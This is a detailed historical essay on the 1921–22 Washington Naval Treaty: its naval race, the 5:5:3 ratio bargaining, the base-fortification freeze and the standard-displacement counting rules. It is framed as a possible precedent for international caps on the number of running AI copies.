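# The Washington Naval Treaty as a precedent for limits on the number of AI copies

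## The naval race of 1916–1921 and why it is compared with AI

The Washington Naval Treaty of February 1922 limited the battleships and aircraft carriers of the United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy. Nakatani (2021), in *Washington Conference 1921-1922*, calls it the first naval disarmament treaty to put practical limits on both the total tonnage and the quality of the great powers' main warships. It stopped a building race among three countries that had just won a war on the same side, and it stayed in force until the end of 1936. People now ask whether rivals could agree on how many copies of AI systems each may run, and the treaty is an example of rivals agreeing to numerical limits on weapons they thought decisive. How well the comparison holds depends partly on what the countries were racing to build and why they wanted to stop.

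### What the ships were for

A battleship was the heaviest fighting ship of its time. It had thick armour and guns with bores of about 12 inches or more, and its main job was to fight other battleships. A battlecruiser was about as large and costly, but its designers gave up some armour for bigger engines so that it could outrun ships of equal armament and catch weaker ones. Contemporaries called both types capital ships.

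Cruisers scouted for the battle fleet and guarded merchant shipping on long routes, which is why Britain, as Nakatani notes, cared more about them than the United States or Japan did. Destroyers, which were small, fast and armed with torpedoes, screened the larger ships and hunted submarines. Submarines had proved effective against merchant shipping, above all Britain's, in the First World War. The few aircraft carriers afloat or under construction were experiments, and their aircraft mostly located the enemy and reported where shells fell.

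Governments judged one another by their capital ships. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, admirals, politicians and ordinary citizens believed that battleships either deterred war or won it, and that a country had to keep adding to them. American naval experts also advised that the tonnage of capital ships (their displacement, or the weight of the ships themselves) was a fair measure of the relative strength of navies, since smaller craft should be in reasonable proportion to it. *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (Harding and Hughes, 1921), the printed speeches of President Warren Harding and his Secretary of State, Charles Evans Hughes, records this advice.

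The British prime minister, David Lloyd George, thought the age of big ships was over, according to The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later*, and the newspaper owner Lord Northcliffe wrote of "probably useless battleships". If they were right, the three powers were ruining themselves over a weapon that was becoming obsolete, and a treaty would limit something of falling value.

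### The three building programmes

In August 1916, while the United States was still neutral, Congress started the race by passing a Naval Act that provided for ten battleships, six battlecruisers, ten scout cruisers, 50 destroyers and 67 submarines. President Woodrow Wilson wanted "incomparably the greatest navy in the world". When the country entered the war in 1917, the shipyards put off most of the battleships and battlecruisers to build destroyers, which were more useful against German submarines.

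The programme continued after the war. The General Board, the navy's planning body, recommended 28 more capital ships, and in 1919 Wilson's administration proposed another 16. Congress disliked the 1919 plan. According to The National Interest, Wilson reasoned that the United States could either join the League of Nations or arm itself for a world of great-power rivalry, and he would keep building as long as it stayed out of the League. By November 1921 American yards had finished one of the original programme's sixteen ships, and some of the others were 60 to over 80 percent complete. The government had spent more than $330 million on the unfinished fifteen. They totalled 618,000 tons, or about 41,000 tons each, according to a press report of Hughes's speech held by the National Library of New Zealand.

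Japan's plan was older, dating from its defence policy of 1907, which named the United States as the likely opponent. The policy called for eight battleships and eight armoured cruisers (later battlecruisers), hence the name "eight-eight fleet". For years the Diet, Japan's parliament, paid for only part of the fleet, and the ships it did pay for went out of date. The battleship *Nagato*, with 16-inch guns, was so far ahead of its predecessors that planners began to discount the older ships and restarted the count to sixteen from *Nagato*. In 1917 the Diet added three battleships in answer to the American Act, and in 1920 it approved the full sixteen ships, for completion by 1927. The last four were to carry 18-inch guns. According to the list in Harding and Hughes, ten of the sixteen still had no keel when the conference met, though builders had already gathered material for two of them.

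Britain entered the race last. It had the largest navy in the world, but most of its ships predated the lessons of Jutland, the 1916 battle between the British and German fleets. The exception was HMS *Hood*, a very large battlecruiser. In 1921 the Admiralty, which ran the navy, approved the G3 design for a battlecruiser of 48,400 tons with nine 16-inch guns and a speed of 32 knots. Its armour was so heavy that historians often class it as a fast battleship. The Admiralty ordered four in October and suspended the orders in mid-November, days after the conference opened. It never ordered the four planned battleships of the companion N3 design, which were about the same size but slower, with 18-inch guns.

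These ships were expensive even for capital ships. *Hood* had cost about £6 million, according to The Dominion's *The British Naval Programme* (1921), and Leo Amery, the Admiralty's parliamentary secretary, hoped that each new ship would cost no more. The former prime minister H. H. Asquith supposed that the four together would cost nearly £30 million, or about £7.5 million each.

Amery also told the House of Commons that the four ships were no challenge to anyone and merely replaced obsolete ones. In the same speech, reported in an August 1921 cable in Papers Past, an archive of New Zealand newspapers, he described whole foreign battle fleets under construction, of a type far more powerful than anything at Jutland. Japanese admirals likewise saw their sixteen ships as a deterrent against the American sixteen. Each programme could be defended as a response to another country's, which is what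 Hughes meant when he told the conference that "one program inevitably leads to another". He concluded that regulating the competition was hopeless and that the powers had to end it.

### The balance in prospect for the mid-1920s

If all the yards had finished their work, Britain would have kept the most capital ships but lost its lead in new ones. In March 1921 a member of the Commons asked how many ships in each navy would incorporate the lessons of the war by 1924 and by 1925. According to Hansard (1921), the record of parliamentary debates, the answer for Britain was one ship in both years, but this was before the G3s were ordered. StrategyPage's later article *An Overlooked Angle on the Naval Arms Limitation Treaties* contains a projection for 1926 that includes the new British ships.

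| Capital ships, if all plans had gone ahead | Britain | United States | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the lessons of the war, 1924 (Hansard) | 1 | 18 | 8 |
| With the lessons of the war, 1925 (Hansard) | 1 | 18 | 11 |
| Completed 1920–26 (StrategyPage) | 9 | 18 | 16 |
| Completed 1914–26 (StrategyPage) | 28 | 27 | 24 |
| Completed 1905–26 (StrategyPage) | 51 | 35 | 26 |

The bottom row makes Britain look strongest, but its ships were worth the least. StrategyPage puts the first-line life of a battleship of the period at only about ten years, so ships from before the war would have been obsolete by 1926. Excluding them removes 23 British ships, eight American and two Japanese. By StrategyPage's table, that leaves Britain with 28 modern ships. (Its text gives 18, which looks like an error, since the table agrees with its other figures.) Of those 28, 19 dated from 1914–20 and were also ageing.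 Britain ranks third in the newest ships, and Nakatani says that continuing the race was Britain's worst prospect because the Royal Navy could finish only third.

The official forecasts differed. Five months after the Hansard reply, Amery expected Japan to have eight of the new ships by 1925 and sixteen by 1928, and the United States to have twelve by 1925. His American figure included only ships of over 43,000 tons, which explains part of the difference. A navy's estimated strength depended a good deal on which ships the forecaster counted as modern, so negotiators would need a rule that left less room for choice.

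### Why the governments wanted to stop

Of the three, Japan was in the worst position to pay. Its naval budget rose more than fivefold, from about ¥85 million in 1915 to about ¥484 million in 1921, and wartime inflation explains only part of the increase. By then, The National Interest reports, the navy took almost a third of the national budget. 1914-1918-Online's *War Finance (Japan)* finds that total military spending stayed above 25 percent of government spending in every year from 1894 to 1945, so in 1921 the navy alone took a larger share than the army and navy together did in the leanest years. The navy's share is roughly consistent with a March 1921 cable from Tokyo in Auckland Star's *Japan's Big Fleet* (1921), which reported that the Diet had voted half the national revenue for armaments, army included.

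Japan's economy was also shrinking, by one estimate by more than 8 percent in 1921, and the government was looking for loans from Wall Street, in the country it was racing. Admiral Katō Tomosaburō, the navy minister, had championed the eight-eight fleet, but he now complained that national wealth had not kept pace with naval spending and that he was at his "wit's end". StrategyPage supposes that Japan would have run out of money first and then had to choose between giving up its rank as a naval power and going to war. Nobody can test that, but Katō plainly foresaw that the money would run out.

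He also saw that Japan could gain from a limit. The National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22* explains that a mutual reduction would hold down the American fleet as well as his own. For the poorer competitor, this is the best argument for a ceiling, because without one the richer country builds more.

Britain was in debt and in a slump. Its gross domestic product fell by 9.7 percent in 1921, a drop it did not see again until 2020, and even conservative newspapers that usually supported the navy demanded cuts. Lloyd George disliked the idea of American superiority at sea and had talked of pawning his shirt to prevent it. But in December 1920 he told his colleagues that deciding to compete with the United States at sea would be the biggest decision since 1914, and perhaps bigger than that one, because Britain would be up against the greatest resources in the world.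 Britain also owed the United States war debts, and he feared that the Americans might answer a naval challenge with harsh repayment terms. He was so determined to cut spending that he offered the post of First Lord of the Admiralty to Lord Rothermere, a press owner who had been attacking the "folly of the big battleship", but Rothermere declined.

In the United States the pressure came from Congress. The country could afford the race better than any other, and Harding, who took office in March 1921, had campaigned for a big navy. Senator William Borah of Idaho, who had fought to keep the United States out of the League, wanted to show that staying out did not require more arms. He introduced a resolution asking the president to invite Britain and Japan to negotiate a substantial reduction in naval spending, and Congress adopted it overwhelmingly. Others argued that the money would do more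 good at home. Harding gave way, though a month before the conference he told a friendly journalist that if the others refused to agree, the United States would race in earnest. The three governments therefore wanted an agreement for different reasons, and the United States, which was under the least financial strain, could make the first offer.

Figures from after the treaty give some idea of how far it relieved national budgets. In 1924–25, according to Hansard (1925), the navy took about 15 percent of Japan's national expenditure and about 7 percent of Britain's. A member of Parliament objected that the percentages were misleading, because heavy interest on Britain's national debt swelled its total spending and made the navy's share look small. This problem matters less when comparing Japan's share over time. That share seems to have fallen by about half in three or four years, although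 the 1925 figure leaves out a special war fund and the earlier and later estimates may not rest on the same accounts.

### Limits on number, limits on power, and AI copies

A quantitative limit caps how much of something a party may hold in total, while a qualitative limit caps how powerful a single unit may be. The plan Hughes put to the conference included both, as The Spectator (1921) reported that month. It limited Britain and the United States to 500,000 tons of capital ships each and Japan to 300,000, and it allowed no new ship above 35,000 tons, which was less than *Hood*. Under both limits, a navy with 500,000 tons could eventually own 14 ships of the largest size or 20 ships of 25,000 tons. Without the limit on size, the same navy could build ten ships as big as the G3, and the race would continue with bigger ships and bigger guns. If the plan had limited only size, each power could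 have built as many 35,000-ton ships as it could pay for.

An AI copy is one running instance of a trained AI model, working on its own task. Training produces a large file of numbers, and whoever has the file can run many copies at once, limited mainly by how much computing hardware they own. Someone who thinks of each copy as a worker or a soldier may treat the total as a measure of national power, much as admirals treated capital ships, and may want a ceiling on it for similar reasons. Such people look to the Washington treaty because rival powers accepted unequal ceilings on the ships by which they ranked themselves, in the middle of a race, and some of them scrapped ships they had half built. In the treaty's terms, a cap on the number of copies would be a quantitative limit, and a cap on the capability of the model behind each copy a qualitative one. The comparison is weaker when it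 comes to counting, because Hughes could name the ships he wanted scrapped, several of them years from completion, whereas an operator with spare chips can start another copy in minutes.

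## How the 5:5:3 ratio was bargained, 1921–1922

The conference opened in Washington on 12 November 1921. That day, Charles Evans Hughes read out a plan that named the ships each country should scrap. Years later a Japanese ambassador still called the speech a "bombshell", according to the State Department's *Memorandum by the Secretary of State*.

Hughes began this way because earlier efforts had failed. The Hague peace conferences of 1899 and 1907 had both discussed limiting armaments, but ended with resolutions recommending that governments study the matter. He wanted a programme that governments could carry out at once, and he kept it under politicians' control. The treaty text at ibiblio lists the American delegates as Hughes, Henry Cabot Lodge, Oscar Underwood and Elihu Root. None was a naval officer, and Lodge and Underwood were senators from opposite parties, which would help when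 the Senate voted on a treaty. The historian Ernest May, in his foreword to Goldstein and Maurer's *The Washington Conference, 1921-22* (1994), writes that the proposal and its instant popularity surprised the admirals and left them powerless.

### The ships on Hughes's list

Under the plan, the United States, Britain and Japan would stop building capital ships for at least ten years, abandon those under construction and scrap many older ones. The figures below come from the proposal printed in Harding and Hughes and from The Spectator's *The Washington Conference*.

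| Proposal of 12 November 1921 | United States | Britain | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| New ships to give up | 15 (618,000 tons) | 4 (172,000 tons) | 7 (289,100 tons) |
| Older ships to scrap | 15 (227,740 tons) | 19 (411,375 tons) | 10 (159,828 tons) |
| Total tonnage to go | 845,740 | 583,375 | 448,928 |
| Ships to keep | 18 | 22 | 10 |
| Eventual ceiling in tons | 500,000 | 500,000 | 300,000 |

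An Associated Press report in The Tampa Times gave the total as 66 ships and 1,878,043 tons. The tonnage includes the four new British battlecruisers, but the ship count does not, presumably because Britain had not laid their keels. Japan was also to drop eight ships it had planned but not started, and the proposal assigned no tonnage to them.

Unfinished ships made up 73 percent of the tonnage the United States would give up and 64 percent of Japan's. Britain would lose mostly old ships, with new ones making up only 29 percent of its tonnage. Hughes could therefore say that the United States was making the largest sacrifice. The size of that sacrifice depends on whether Congress, which was already pressing for cuts, would have paid to finish all fifteen American ships.

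Most of the plan for capital ships survived the bargaining. The treaty raised the ceilings by 5 percent, to 525,000 tons for the United States and Britain and 315,000 for Japan. It still required the United States to scrap 30 existing or planned ships, Britain 23 and Japan 17. The main change was which new ships the navies could keep.

### Counting existing strength

Hughes said he had not chosen a ratio for Japan. In a telegram to his ambassador in Tokyo, the State Department's *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Japan (Warren)*, he explained that he had counted the existing navies plus the work already done on unfinished ships. A ship 50 percent complete counted as half a ship of her size, according to a press report held by the National Library of New Zealand. By this measure, Hughes wrote, Japan's strength was closer to 50 percent of America's than to 60, so 60 was a generous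 offer.

Hughes had a good reason for starting from existing strength. If each government could claim the fleet its national needs required, each would exaggerate those needs, and the arms race would continue as a competition over claims. Nobody could measure needs the way inspectors could measure ships. But counting unfinished ships as existing strength was a choice, and it favoured the United States, which had the most tonnage under construction.

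By the proposal's figures, the United States would keep about 500,000 tons of ships, Britain 604,000 and Japan 300,000. Adding the older ships on the scrap lists gives completed fleets of about 728,000, 1,016,000 and 460,000 tons, although Britain had already disposed of some of its older ships. In finished ships alone, the United States had roughly 72 percent of Britain's strength, and Japan had 63 percent of America's. Unfinished ships counted in proportion to their completion. If the fifteen unfinished American ships were half complete on average, they added 309,000 tons and brought the United States level with Britain, whose four new ships added no tonnage. The same rule lowered Japan's share because Japan had much less under construction.

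The battleship *Mutsu*, of about 33,800 tons, complicated the count. Hughes had listed her among the unfinished Japanese ships, but Japanese newspapers insisted the navy had already commissioned her. Counting her as finished and leaving out all unfinished ships gave Japan 68 percent of American strength, close to what its navy was demanding.

Britain's acceptance of equality was the larger historical change, since the Royal Navy had long been the world's biggest, but it caused less trouble at the conference. In a dissertation on the decision, Gamble notes that scholars have emphasised Britain's economic weakness. British ministers also thought a war with the United States very unlikely, whereas Japan's admirals were planning for one.

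### Why Japan wanted 70 percent

In July 1921 a special committee of the Japanese navy told the navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, that Japan "absolutely requires" at least 70 percent of American strength. The figure dated from 1907. Sadao Asada, in his chapter of Goldstein and Maurer, traces it to the rule that a fleet crossing the Pacific to attack would need to be at least 50 percent stronger than the fleet awaiting it.

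At 10:7, the United States has 1.43 times Japan's strength, which is below the 1.5 times that an attacker needs. At 10:6 it has 1.67 times, which is above it. The threshold is a Japanese fleet two thirds the size of the American one, which falls between the two ratios the governments were arguing about. Under the treaty's final ceilings, Japan would have needed 350,000 tons to reach two thirds, but it received 315,000, a shortfall equal to one new battleship of 35,000 tons.

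Japanese intelligence reported that American planners also thought they needed a superiority of three to two to advance into the western Pacific and cut off Japan's trade. Vice-Admiral Katō Kanji, the delegation's chief naval expert and no relation of the minister, found this natural, because planners with the same premises and data should reach the same conclusions. Since both navies used the same threshold, no ratio could satisfy both. The United States could not be confident of relieving the Philippines, which it governed, with a fleet less than 1.5 times the size of Japan's, and Japan could not be confident of stopping a fleet larger than that.

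The difference looks larger still under the square law, which the British engineer Frederick Lanchester published during the First World War. Under this law, a fleet's fighting strength rises with the square of its numbers, because a larger fleet fires more shells and spreads the enemy's fire over more targets. Japan would have 0.49 (0.7 × 0.7) of American fighting strength at 10:7 and 0.36 (0.6 × 0.6) at 10:6. With one seventh fewer ships, it would lose about a quarter of its fighting strength.

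| Japan's share of American tonnage | American superiority | Japan's share of fighting strength (square law) | American loss on the way that would make the battle even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 percent | 1.43 | 0.49 | 30 percent |
| 65 percent | 1.54 | 0.42 | 35 percent |
| 60 percent | 1.67 | 0.36 | 40 percent |

The law assumes that the ships are equally good, that each can fire at any enemy ship, that gunners move to a new target as soon as they sink the old one, and that both fleets fight to the end. Sea battles seldom came close to these conditions. The treaty limits were also set in tons, and two fleets of equal tonnage could differ in age, speed and armour.

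Even under the law, a Japanese fleet with 70 percent of American strength would lose a straight fight, leaving the Americans with about seven of their ten ships afloat. Japanese plans depended on the Americans losing strength on the way or arriving in parts. One version assumed that Japan would meet the American Pacific fleet first and the Atlantic fleet later. If each American fleet is worth five units, a Japanese fleet of seven beats the first and has 4.9 left, which makes the second battle almost even. A fleet of six also wins the first battle, but it has only 3.3 left to face the next five. The difference between six and seven decides the war if the American commanders divide their fleet, but they had every reason to unite it before sailing.

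The 1.5 rule was therefore less exact than the dispute over it suggests. Naval officers based it on their judgement, supported by war games and manoeuvres, and nobody could use it to predict what would happen at 1.43 or at 1.67. But Asada calls the 70 percent figure an obsession in the Japanese navy, and a minister who accepted less would have to answer to officers who believed in it.

### The two Katōs

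Katō Tomosaburō had ignored the committee's paper and arrived in Washington free to negotiate as he saw fit. He was "dumbfounded" when Hughes read out his plan, but decided almost at once that Japan had to accept it. In the conference hall he accepted the plan in principle and, The Spectator reported, added that Japan had never claimed a navy equal to Britain's or America's. He later asked publicly for slightly more than 60 percent.

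He argued that the World War had shown armaments to be useless without the economic strength to support them, and that Japan should keep a peacetime force in proportion to its means. In 1919 he had told a committee of the Diet that Japan could not compete with the United States. He concluded that the essence of national defence was to avoid war with America through diplomacy. He also thought that American bases in the western Pacific mattered more than a few points in the ratio.

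Katō Kanji also started from America's industrial power but reached the opposite conclusion. He argued that a country that could build ships so fast after a war began could manage with a small navy in peacetime. Japan could not, because a long war would wear it down, so it needed a large fleet at the outset and an early, decisive battle. He also argued that Japan, as a sovereign state, had a right to equality, so 70 percent was already its greatest concession. He saw the American plan as an unequal treaty that would replace Japanese supremacy in the Far East with American supremacy.

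Kanji's case is weakest on what would have happened without a treaty. The United States could outbuild Japan in peace as well as in war, so rejecting 60 percent would not have secured 70. On paper, Japan would nearly have matched the United States in the newest ships, but the United States could have added more and Japan was short of money. A 60 percent ceiling was probably better for Japan than anything it could have gotten by building.

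Kanji tried to bypass his chief, the minister, by ordering a telegraph officer to send his dissent to the Naval General Staff in Tokyo. But the minister's deputy in Tokyo had already won him the approval of the government and of Admiral Tōgō, the hero of the war with Russia. On the day Japan accepted the ratio, Kanji wept and shouted that, for him, war with America began now. The quarrel outlasted the conference and shaped Japanese naval politics into the 1930s.

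### Closing the gap: bases, *Mutsu* and the alliance

At the start of December, Katō Tomosaburō discussed his problem with Arthur Balfour, the head of the British delegation, and then with Balfour and Hughes together. Navy General Board places the private talks in Hughes's home. Katō told the two men that he believed Japan was entitled to 70 percent but did not want to argue the technical point. He asked how, if he gave way, he could justify it to his own people. These remarks come from minutes that were still unpublished in 1936, when an American official read passages from them at a meeting in Washington. Pell's *Memorandum of Conversation* records what the official read.

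He then suggested that it would help him if the United States agreed to add nothing to its defences and naval bases in Guam, the Philippines and Hawaii, because news of American fortifications on Pacific islands always caused alarm in Japan. Japan would do the same in Formosa (now Taiwan), the Pescadores and Oshima. Even then, he said, he would find 60 percent hard to accept.

Hughes doubted that Americans would give up the right to fortify their own territory. He first suggested, as a purely personal idea, that either country could fortify if it gave notice, and the other could then leave the whole naval agreement and resume building ships. Under that arrangement, a decision about one island could have ended the limits on battleships. He then said his delegation might consider a freeze on fortifications, but only if Japan also accepted the American naval plan and a wider political treaty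 on the Pacific.

Article XIX of the final treaty contains the freeze. According to Papers Past's *Arms Conference*, by late January it covered Guam and the Philippines, British Hong Kong, and Japanese islands including Formosa, the Pescadores and the Bonins. Hawaii was exempt, so Katō did not get everything he had asked for. Singapore was also exempt, so Britain could build a base there.

Article XIX's freeze on bases reduced the American advantage under the ratio. A battle fleet needs fuel, ammunition and dry docks large enough for its ships. Without a major base in Guam or the Philippines, an American fleet would have to fight about 5,000 miles from Hawaii, and a damaged ship might never get home. If a fleet with a superiority of 1.67 lost or left behind one ship in ten on the way, its superiority would fall to 1.5. By the Japanese navy's own rule, the freeze would therefore make up for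 Japan's lower ratio if it reduced American strength by more than a tenth.

How much the United States gave up is harder to judge. According to Pell, an American admiral pointed out in 1936 that the country had held the Philippines for 38 years without fortifying them, and an army general called them indefensible. If Congress was never going to pay for the bases, Hughes gave up little. But these officers were speaking after fourteen years under the freeze, and at the conference Hughes had treated a public demand to fortify Guam as a real possibility.

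Some Americans thought that Japan had planned the exchange from the beginning. Teaching American History's *A Naval View of the Washington Treaties* (1922) reprints a critic who dismissed the argument over 60 or 70 percent as "a cloud of dust" that hid Japan's real objective. If he meant the bases, Katō Tomosaburō's priorities give the claim some support. The dispute inside the Japanese delegation is evidence against it, since Kanji fought the ratio in private and tried to overturn it by secret telegram.

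*Mutsu* was the other obstacle. Katō told Hughes and Balfour that she had been practically complete for months, had steamed 500 miles under her own power and had just entered service. Public donations, including gifts from schoolchildren, had paid for part of her, and he could hardly explain scrapping her. But the American plan let each navy keep only one recently completed ship of the largest kind: *Hood* for Britain, *Maryland* for the United States and *Nagato* for Japan. Keeping *Mutsu* as well would give Japan two.

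The United States agreed in mid-December that Japan could keep *Mutsu*. In return, the Americans completed two more battleships of *Maryland*'s class, and Britain gained the right to build two new ships within the 35,000-ton limit. Saving one ship thus added four others to the navies' allowances. All three navies gave up more old ships, and the total tonnage hardly changed, but Britain was again building battleships during the holiday. Austen Chamberlain told the House of Commons that Britain had been ready to accept the original American plan, but that *Mutsu* made a considerable difference to the efficiency of the Japanese fleet (Hansard, 1922).

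The American delegates also made it clear that they would not sign a naval treaty while Britain kept its 1902 alliance with Japan. The United States feared that it might one day face both partners, whose combined fleets would exceed its own by eight to five under the ratio. The Four-Power Treaty of 13 December 1921 replaced the alliance with a promise by the United States, Britain, Japan and France to respect one another's Pacific islands and to consult in a dispute. Japan lost an ally, although Katō said that the new agreement would greatly help him defend the ratio at home.

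### What the intercepted telegrams changed

The American delegation also knew what Tokyo was instructing its delegates to do, because a government office known as the Black Chamber, under Herbert Yardley, was intercepting and decoding the telegrams. In the best-known one, of 28 November, Tokyo told Katō to work for 10:6.5 but allowed him to fall back on 10:6, with a guarantee about Pacific defences, if he could not get it. Hughes therefore knew the lowest ratio Japan would accept, and could hold to his own ratio with little fear of breaking up the conference.

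The telegrams probably made less difference than this suggests. About a week after the opening speech, before Tokyo sent that instruction, Hughes had told his ambassador that 10:6 was essential, and his argument from existing strength left him little room to compromise. Katō had decided to accept the American plan almost as soon as he heard it.

Without the decoding, the worst plausible outcome for the United States was a compromise at 10:6.5. Under the final ceilings, that ratio would have given Japan another 26,250 tons, less than one new battleship, and left American superiority at 1.54, still above the level that worried Japanese planners. The codebreakers may have mattered more for the other half of the bargain, because the telegram identified a freeze on Pacific defences as the condition for agreement, although Katō asked for the freeze himself within days.

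### France, Italy and the ships without a ceiling

Hughes had left France and Italy out of his opening proposal because the war had distorted the strength of their navies. When the delegates discussed limits for the two countries in December, basing them on existing strength was harsh on France, which had stopped building ships during the war while its industry supplied the army. The French delegation at first demanded 350,000 tons, slightly more than Japan was to have. It was offered 175,000, one third of the American and British ceilings.

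Italy's conditions were a navy as large as France's and a limit as low as possible, as the National Library of New Zealand reported on 15 December. Both suited a poor country, since a low limit would restrain France at no cost to Italy. The French thought parity unjustified because they had an Atlantic coast and a large overseas empire to protect as well as the Mediterranean.

France gave way because Britain and the United States pressed it together and Hughes appealed directly to Aristide Briand, the French prime minister. Briand accepted 175,000 tons for capital ships. Since France had no early prospect of building a large battle fleet, he gave up tonnage that the country was unlikely to use. But he refused to apply the same proportion to cruisers, destroyers and submarines, which mattered more to France. These ships were cheaper, and he called them defensive.

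That reservation broke up the rest of the American plan. Hughes had wanted to extend the 5:5:3 ratio to every important class of warship, and his proposal of 12 November contained these ceilings:

| Class | United States | Britain | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruisers, flotilla leaders (large destroyers) and destroyers | 450,000 tons | 450,000 tons | 270,000 tons |
| Submarines | 90,000 tons | 90,000 tons | 54,000 tons |
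| Aircraft carriers | 80,000 tons | 80,000 tons | 48,000 tons |

He proposed no limit on naval aircraft, because a navy could readily adapt certain types of commercial aircraft.

Britain wanted to abolish submarines, while France demanded 90,000 tons of them, as much as Hughes had offered each of the two largest navies. A French share in proportion to its battleships would have been about 30,000 tons. According to the Federation of American Scientists, Britain responded to the French demand on 24 December by refusing any limit on smaller warships. Britain needed destroyers and other light craft to hunt submarines, and it could not fix their number until the number of French submarines was fixed.

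Even without France, the powers disagreed about cruisers. Britain, which had the longest trade routes, asked for 450,000 tons of cruisers and offered the United States 300,000 and Japan 250,000. Neither the Americans nor the Japanese had reason to accept such a gap, because cruisers could also be used in battle. Japan later maintained that its acceptance in principle had never committed it to a ratio for these smaller ships.

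For cruisers, the delegates settled for a qualitative limit of 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns per ship. Hughes had already proposed the gun limit for replacement ships, and the tonnage left room for the large cruisers that Britain was completing, so the rule passed with little debate. The New Zealand delegate pointed out in an official report, held by the National Library of New Zealand, that the treaty limited neither the number nor the total tonnage of any power's cruisers. The treaty did cap each power's total carrier tonnage, though far above what Hughes had proposed. The United States and Britain were allowed 135,000 tons each and Japan 81,000, still in the ratio of 5:5:3.

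## What the treaty capped and how it counted, 1922

The five powers signed the treaty on 6 February 1922. Most of its limits were in tons, so the delegates needed a single way to weigh a warship. A battleship could be thousands of tons heavier with full tanks than with empty ones, and navies did not all count the same load. By 4 January the conference's naval experts had agreed on a standard ton and on methods of scrapping, according to the Evening Post's *Technical Problems* (1922).

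### Standard displacement

The official British text, *Treaty between the British Empire, France, Italy, Japan and the United States* (HM Stationery Office, 1924), defines standard displacement as the weight of a ship with her full crew, ready for sea, with all the ammunition, stores, provisions and drinking water she would carry in war, "but without fuel or reserve feed water on board". Reserve feed water is spare fresh water for the ship's boilers. The treaty uses the British ton of 2,240 pounds (1,016 kilograms).

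Leaving fuel out of the tonnage count helped navies that expected to fight far from home, above all the American navy. Naval Gazing's *The Washington Naval Treaty* (2018), a naval history blog post, explains that the obvious method was to weigh ships with full, two-thirds or half loads of fuel and supplies. The American delegates objected that their ships needed more range than other navies' ships because of American commitments in the Pacific. The blog cites no document for this, but the reasoning is sound.

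Suppose two navies each build a battleship to the 35,000-ton limit, one with 6,000 tons of fuel for the Pacific and the other with 2,000 tons for the Mediterranean. If fuel counted towards the limit, the first navy would have 29,000 tons left for everything else, including armour and guns, and the second would have 33,000. The treaty excluded fuel, so both have 35,000. The Pacific ship is still at some disadvantage, because it needs space for the extra fuel and enough power to move the added weight. The argument for excluding fuel would also cover reserve feed water, since longer voyages require more of it.

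No ship ever went to sea in this condition, so treaty tonnage always had to be calculated, and the definition left some details to each navy. In January 1931 Commander Bellairs, a member of Parliament, asked the Admiralty what the tonnage included. According to Hansard (1931), the Royal Navy allowed 320 pounds for each man and his belongings, and its usual number of rounds for each gun. The Admiralty did not know what other navies allowed for men, provisions or ammunition. For a crew of 1,350, the British allowance comes to about 190 tons, roughly half a percent of a 35,000-ton ship, so different assumptions about the crew hardly mattered. Ammunition could matter more, since one 16-inch shell weighed about a ton.

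The powers were satisfied enough with the definition to keep it. The London treaty of 1930 reused it for surface ships and added a separate definition for submarines (NavWeaps, *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*).

The 1922 definition applied only to ships completed after the treaty. Older ships kept the tonnage their own navies had given them, each under its own system. The totals for the existing fleets are therefore not strictly comparable with one another or with the ceilings.

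### The ceilings and the limits on single ships

The treaty set these ceilings in standard displacement. The numbers of ships are simple division.

| | United States | British Empire | Japan | France | Italy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital ships, total tons | 525,000 | 525,000 | 315,000 | 175,000 | 175,000 |
| Equal to ships of 35,000 tons | 15 | 15 | 9 | 5 | 5 |
| Aircraft carriers, total tons | 135,000 | 135,000 | 81,000 | 60,000 | 60,000 |
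| Enough for carriers of 27,000 tons | 5 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 2 |

No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns above 16 inches. Every ceiling on total capital-ship tonnage was a multiple of 35,000 tons. Hughes's opening figures of 500,000 and 300,000 tons would have equaled 14.3 and 8.6 ships of the maximum size, which may be why the negotiators added 5 percent. France and Italy reserved the right to divide their tonnage as they liked, so either could have built seven ships of 25,000 tons instead of five of 35,000.

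The treaty defined a capital ship as any warship built from then on, other than an aircraft carrier, that exceeded 10,000 tons or carried a gun above 8 inches. This threshold was far below the size of a battleship, which made the cap hard to avoid by renaming ships. A 20,000-ton "cruiser" would have been a capital ship, and so would a 5,000-ton ship with a single 10-inch gun. Either would have counted against a navy's battleship tonnage, and the navy could not have started building either one during the building holiday.

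A carrier could displace up to 27,000 tons, although each power could build two of up to 33,000 tons within its total carrier tonnage. No carrier could have guns above 8 inches. A carrier with any guns above 6 inches could have at most ten guns above 5 inches, or eight if it displaced more than 27,000 tons, not counting anti-aircraft guns. Naval Gazing explains that the limit on guns was meant to stop anyone from building a battleship with a flight deck and calling it a carrier.

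The treaty defined a carrier as a ship above 10,000 tons. A capital ship also had to be above 10,000 tons, unless it had large guns. A carrier of 10,000 tons or less without large guns therefore counted towards neither total, and a navy could build as many as it could afford.

### The fleets that the powers kept

The capital-ship ceilings applied to replacement tonnage, meaning the tonnage of new ships built to replace old ones. For the existing fleets, the treaty listed the ships each power could keep, 70 in all. Naming them avoided the argument over which ships counted as modern, an argument that had made the forecasts of 1921 inconsistent. It also let the powers keep ships that exceeded the new limits, such as *Hood* at 41,200 tons.

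The bargain over *Mutsu* allowed extra ships, which would change the totals. The United States would scrap two old ships after completing its two new ones, and Britain would scrap four after completing its two.

| | United States | British Empire | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ships on the list | 18 | 22 | 10 |
| Their tonnage | 500,650 | 580,450 | 301,320 |
| Ships after the permitted additions | 18 | 20 | 10 |
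| Their tonnage | 525,850 | 558,950 | 301,320 |
| Actual ratio, United States = 5 | 5 | 5.31 | 2.87 |
| Newest ships (post-Jutland) | 3 | 3 | 2 |

Japan began with slightly more than 60 percent of American tonnage, but the two additional American ships reduced this to 57 percent, below the nominal 60 percent. Japan accepted the reduction as part of the deal that let it keep *Mutsu*. With that ship, Japan had two of the newest ships to America's three, or 67 percent, almost the share that its admirals had demanded for the whole fleet. Britain kept 6 percent more tonnage than the United States, but its surplus was in older ships.

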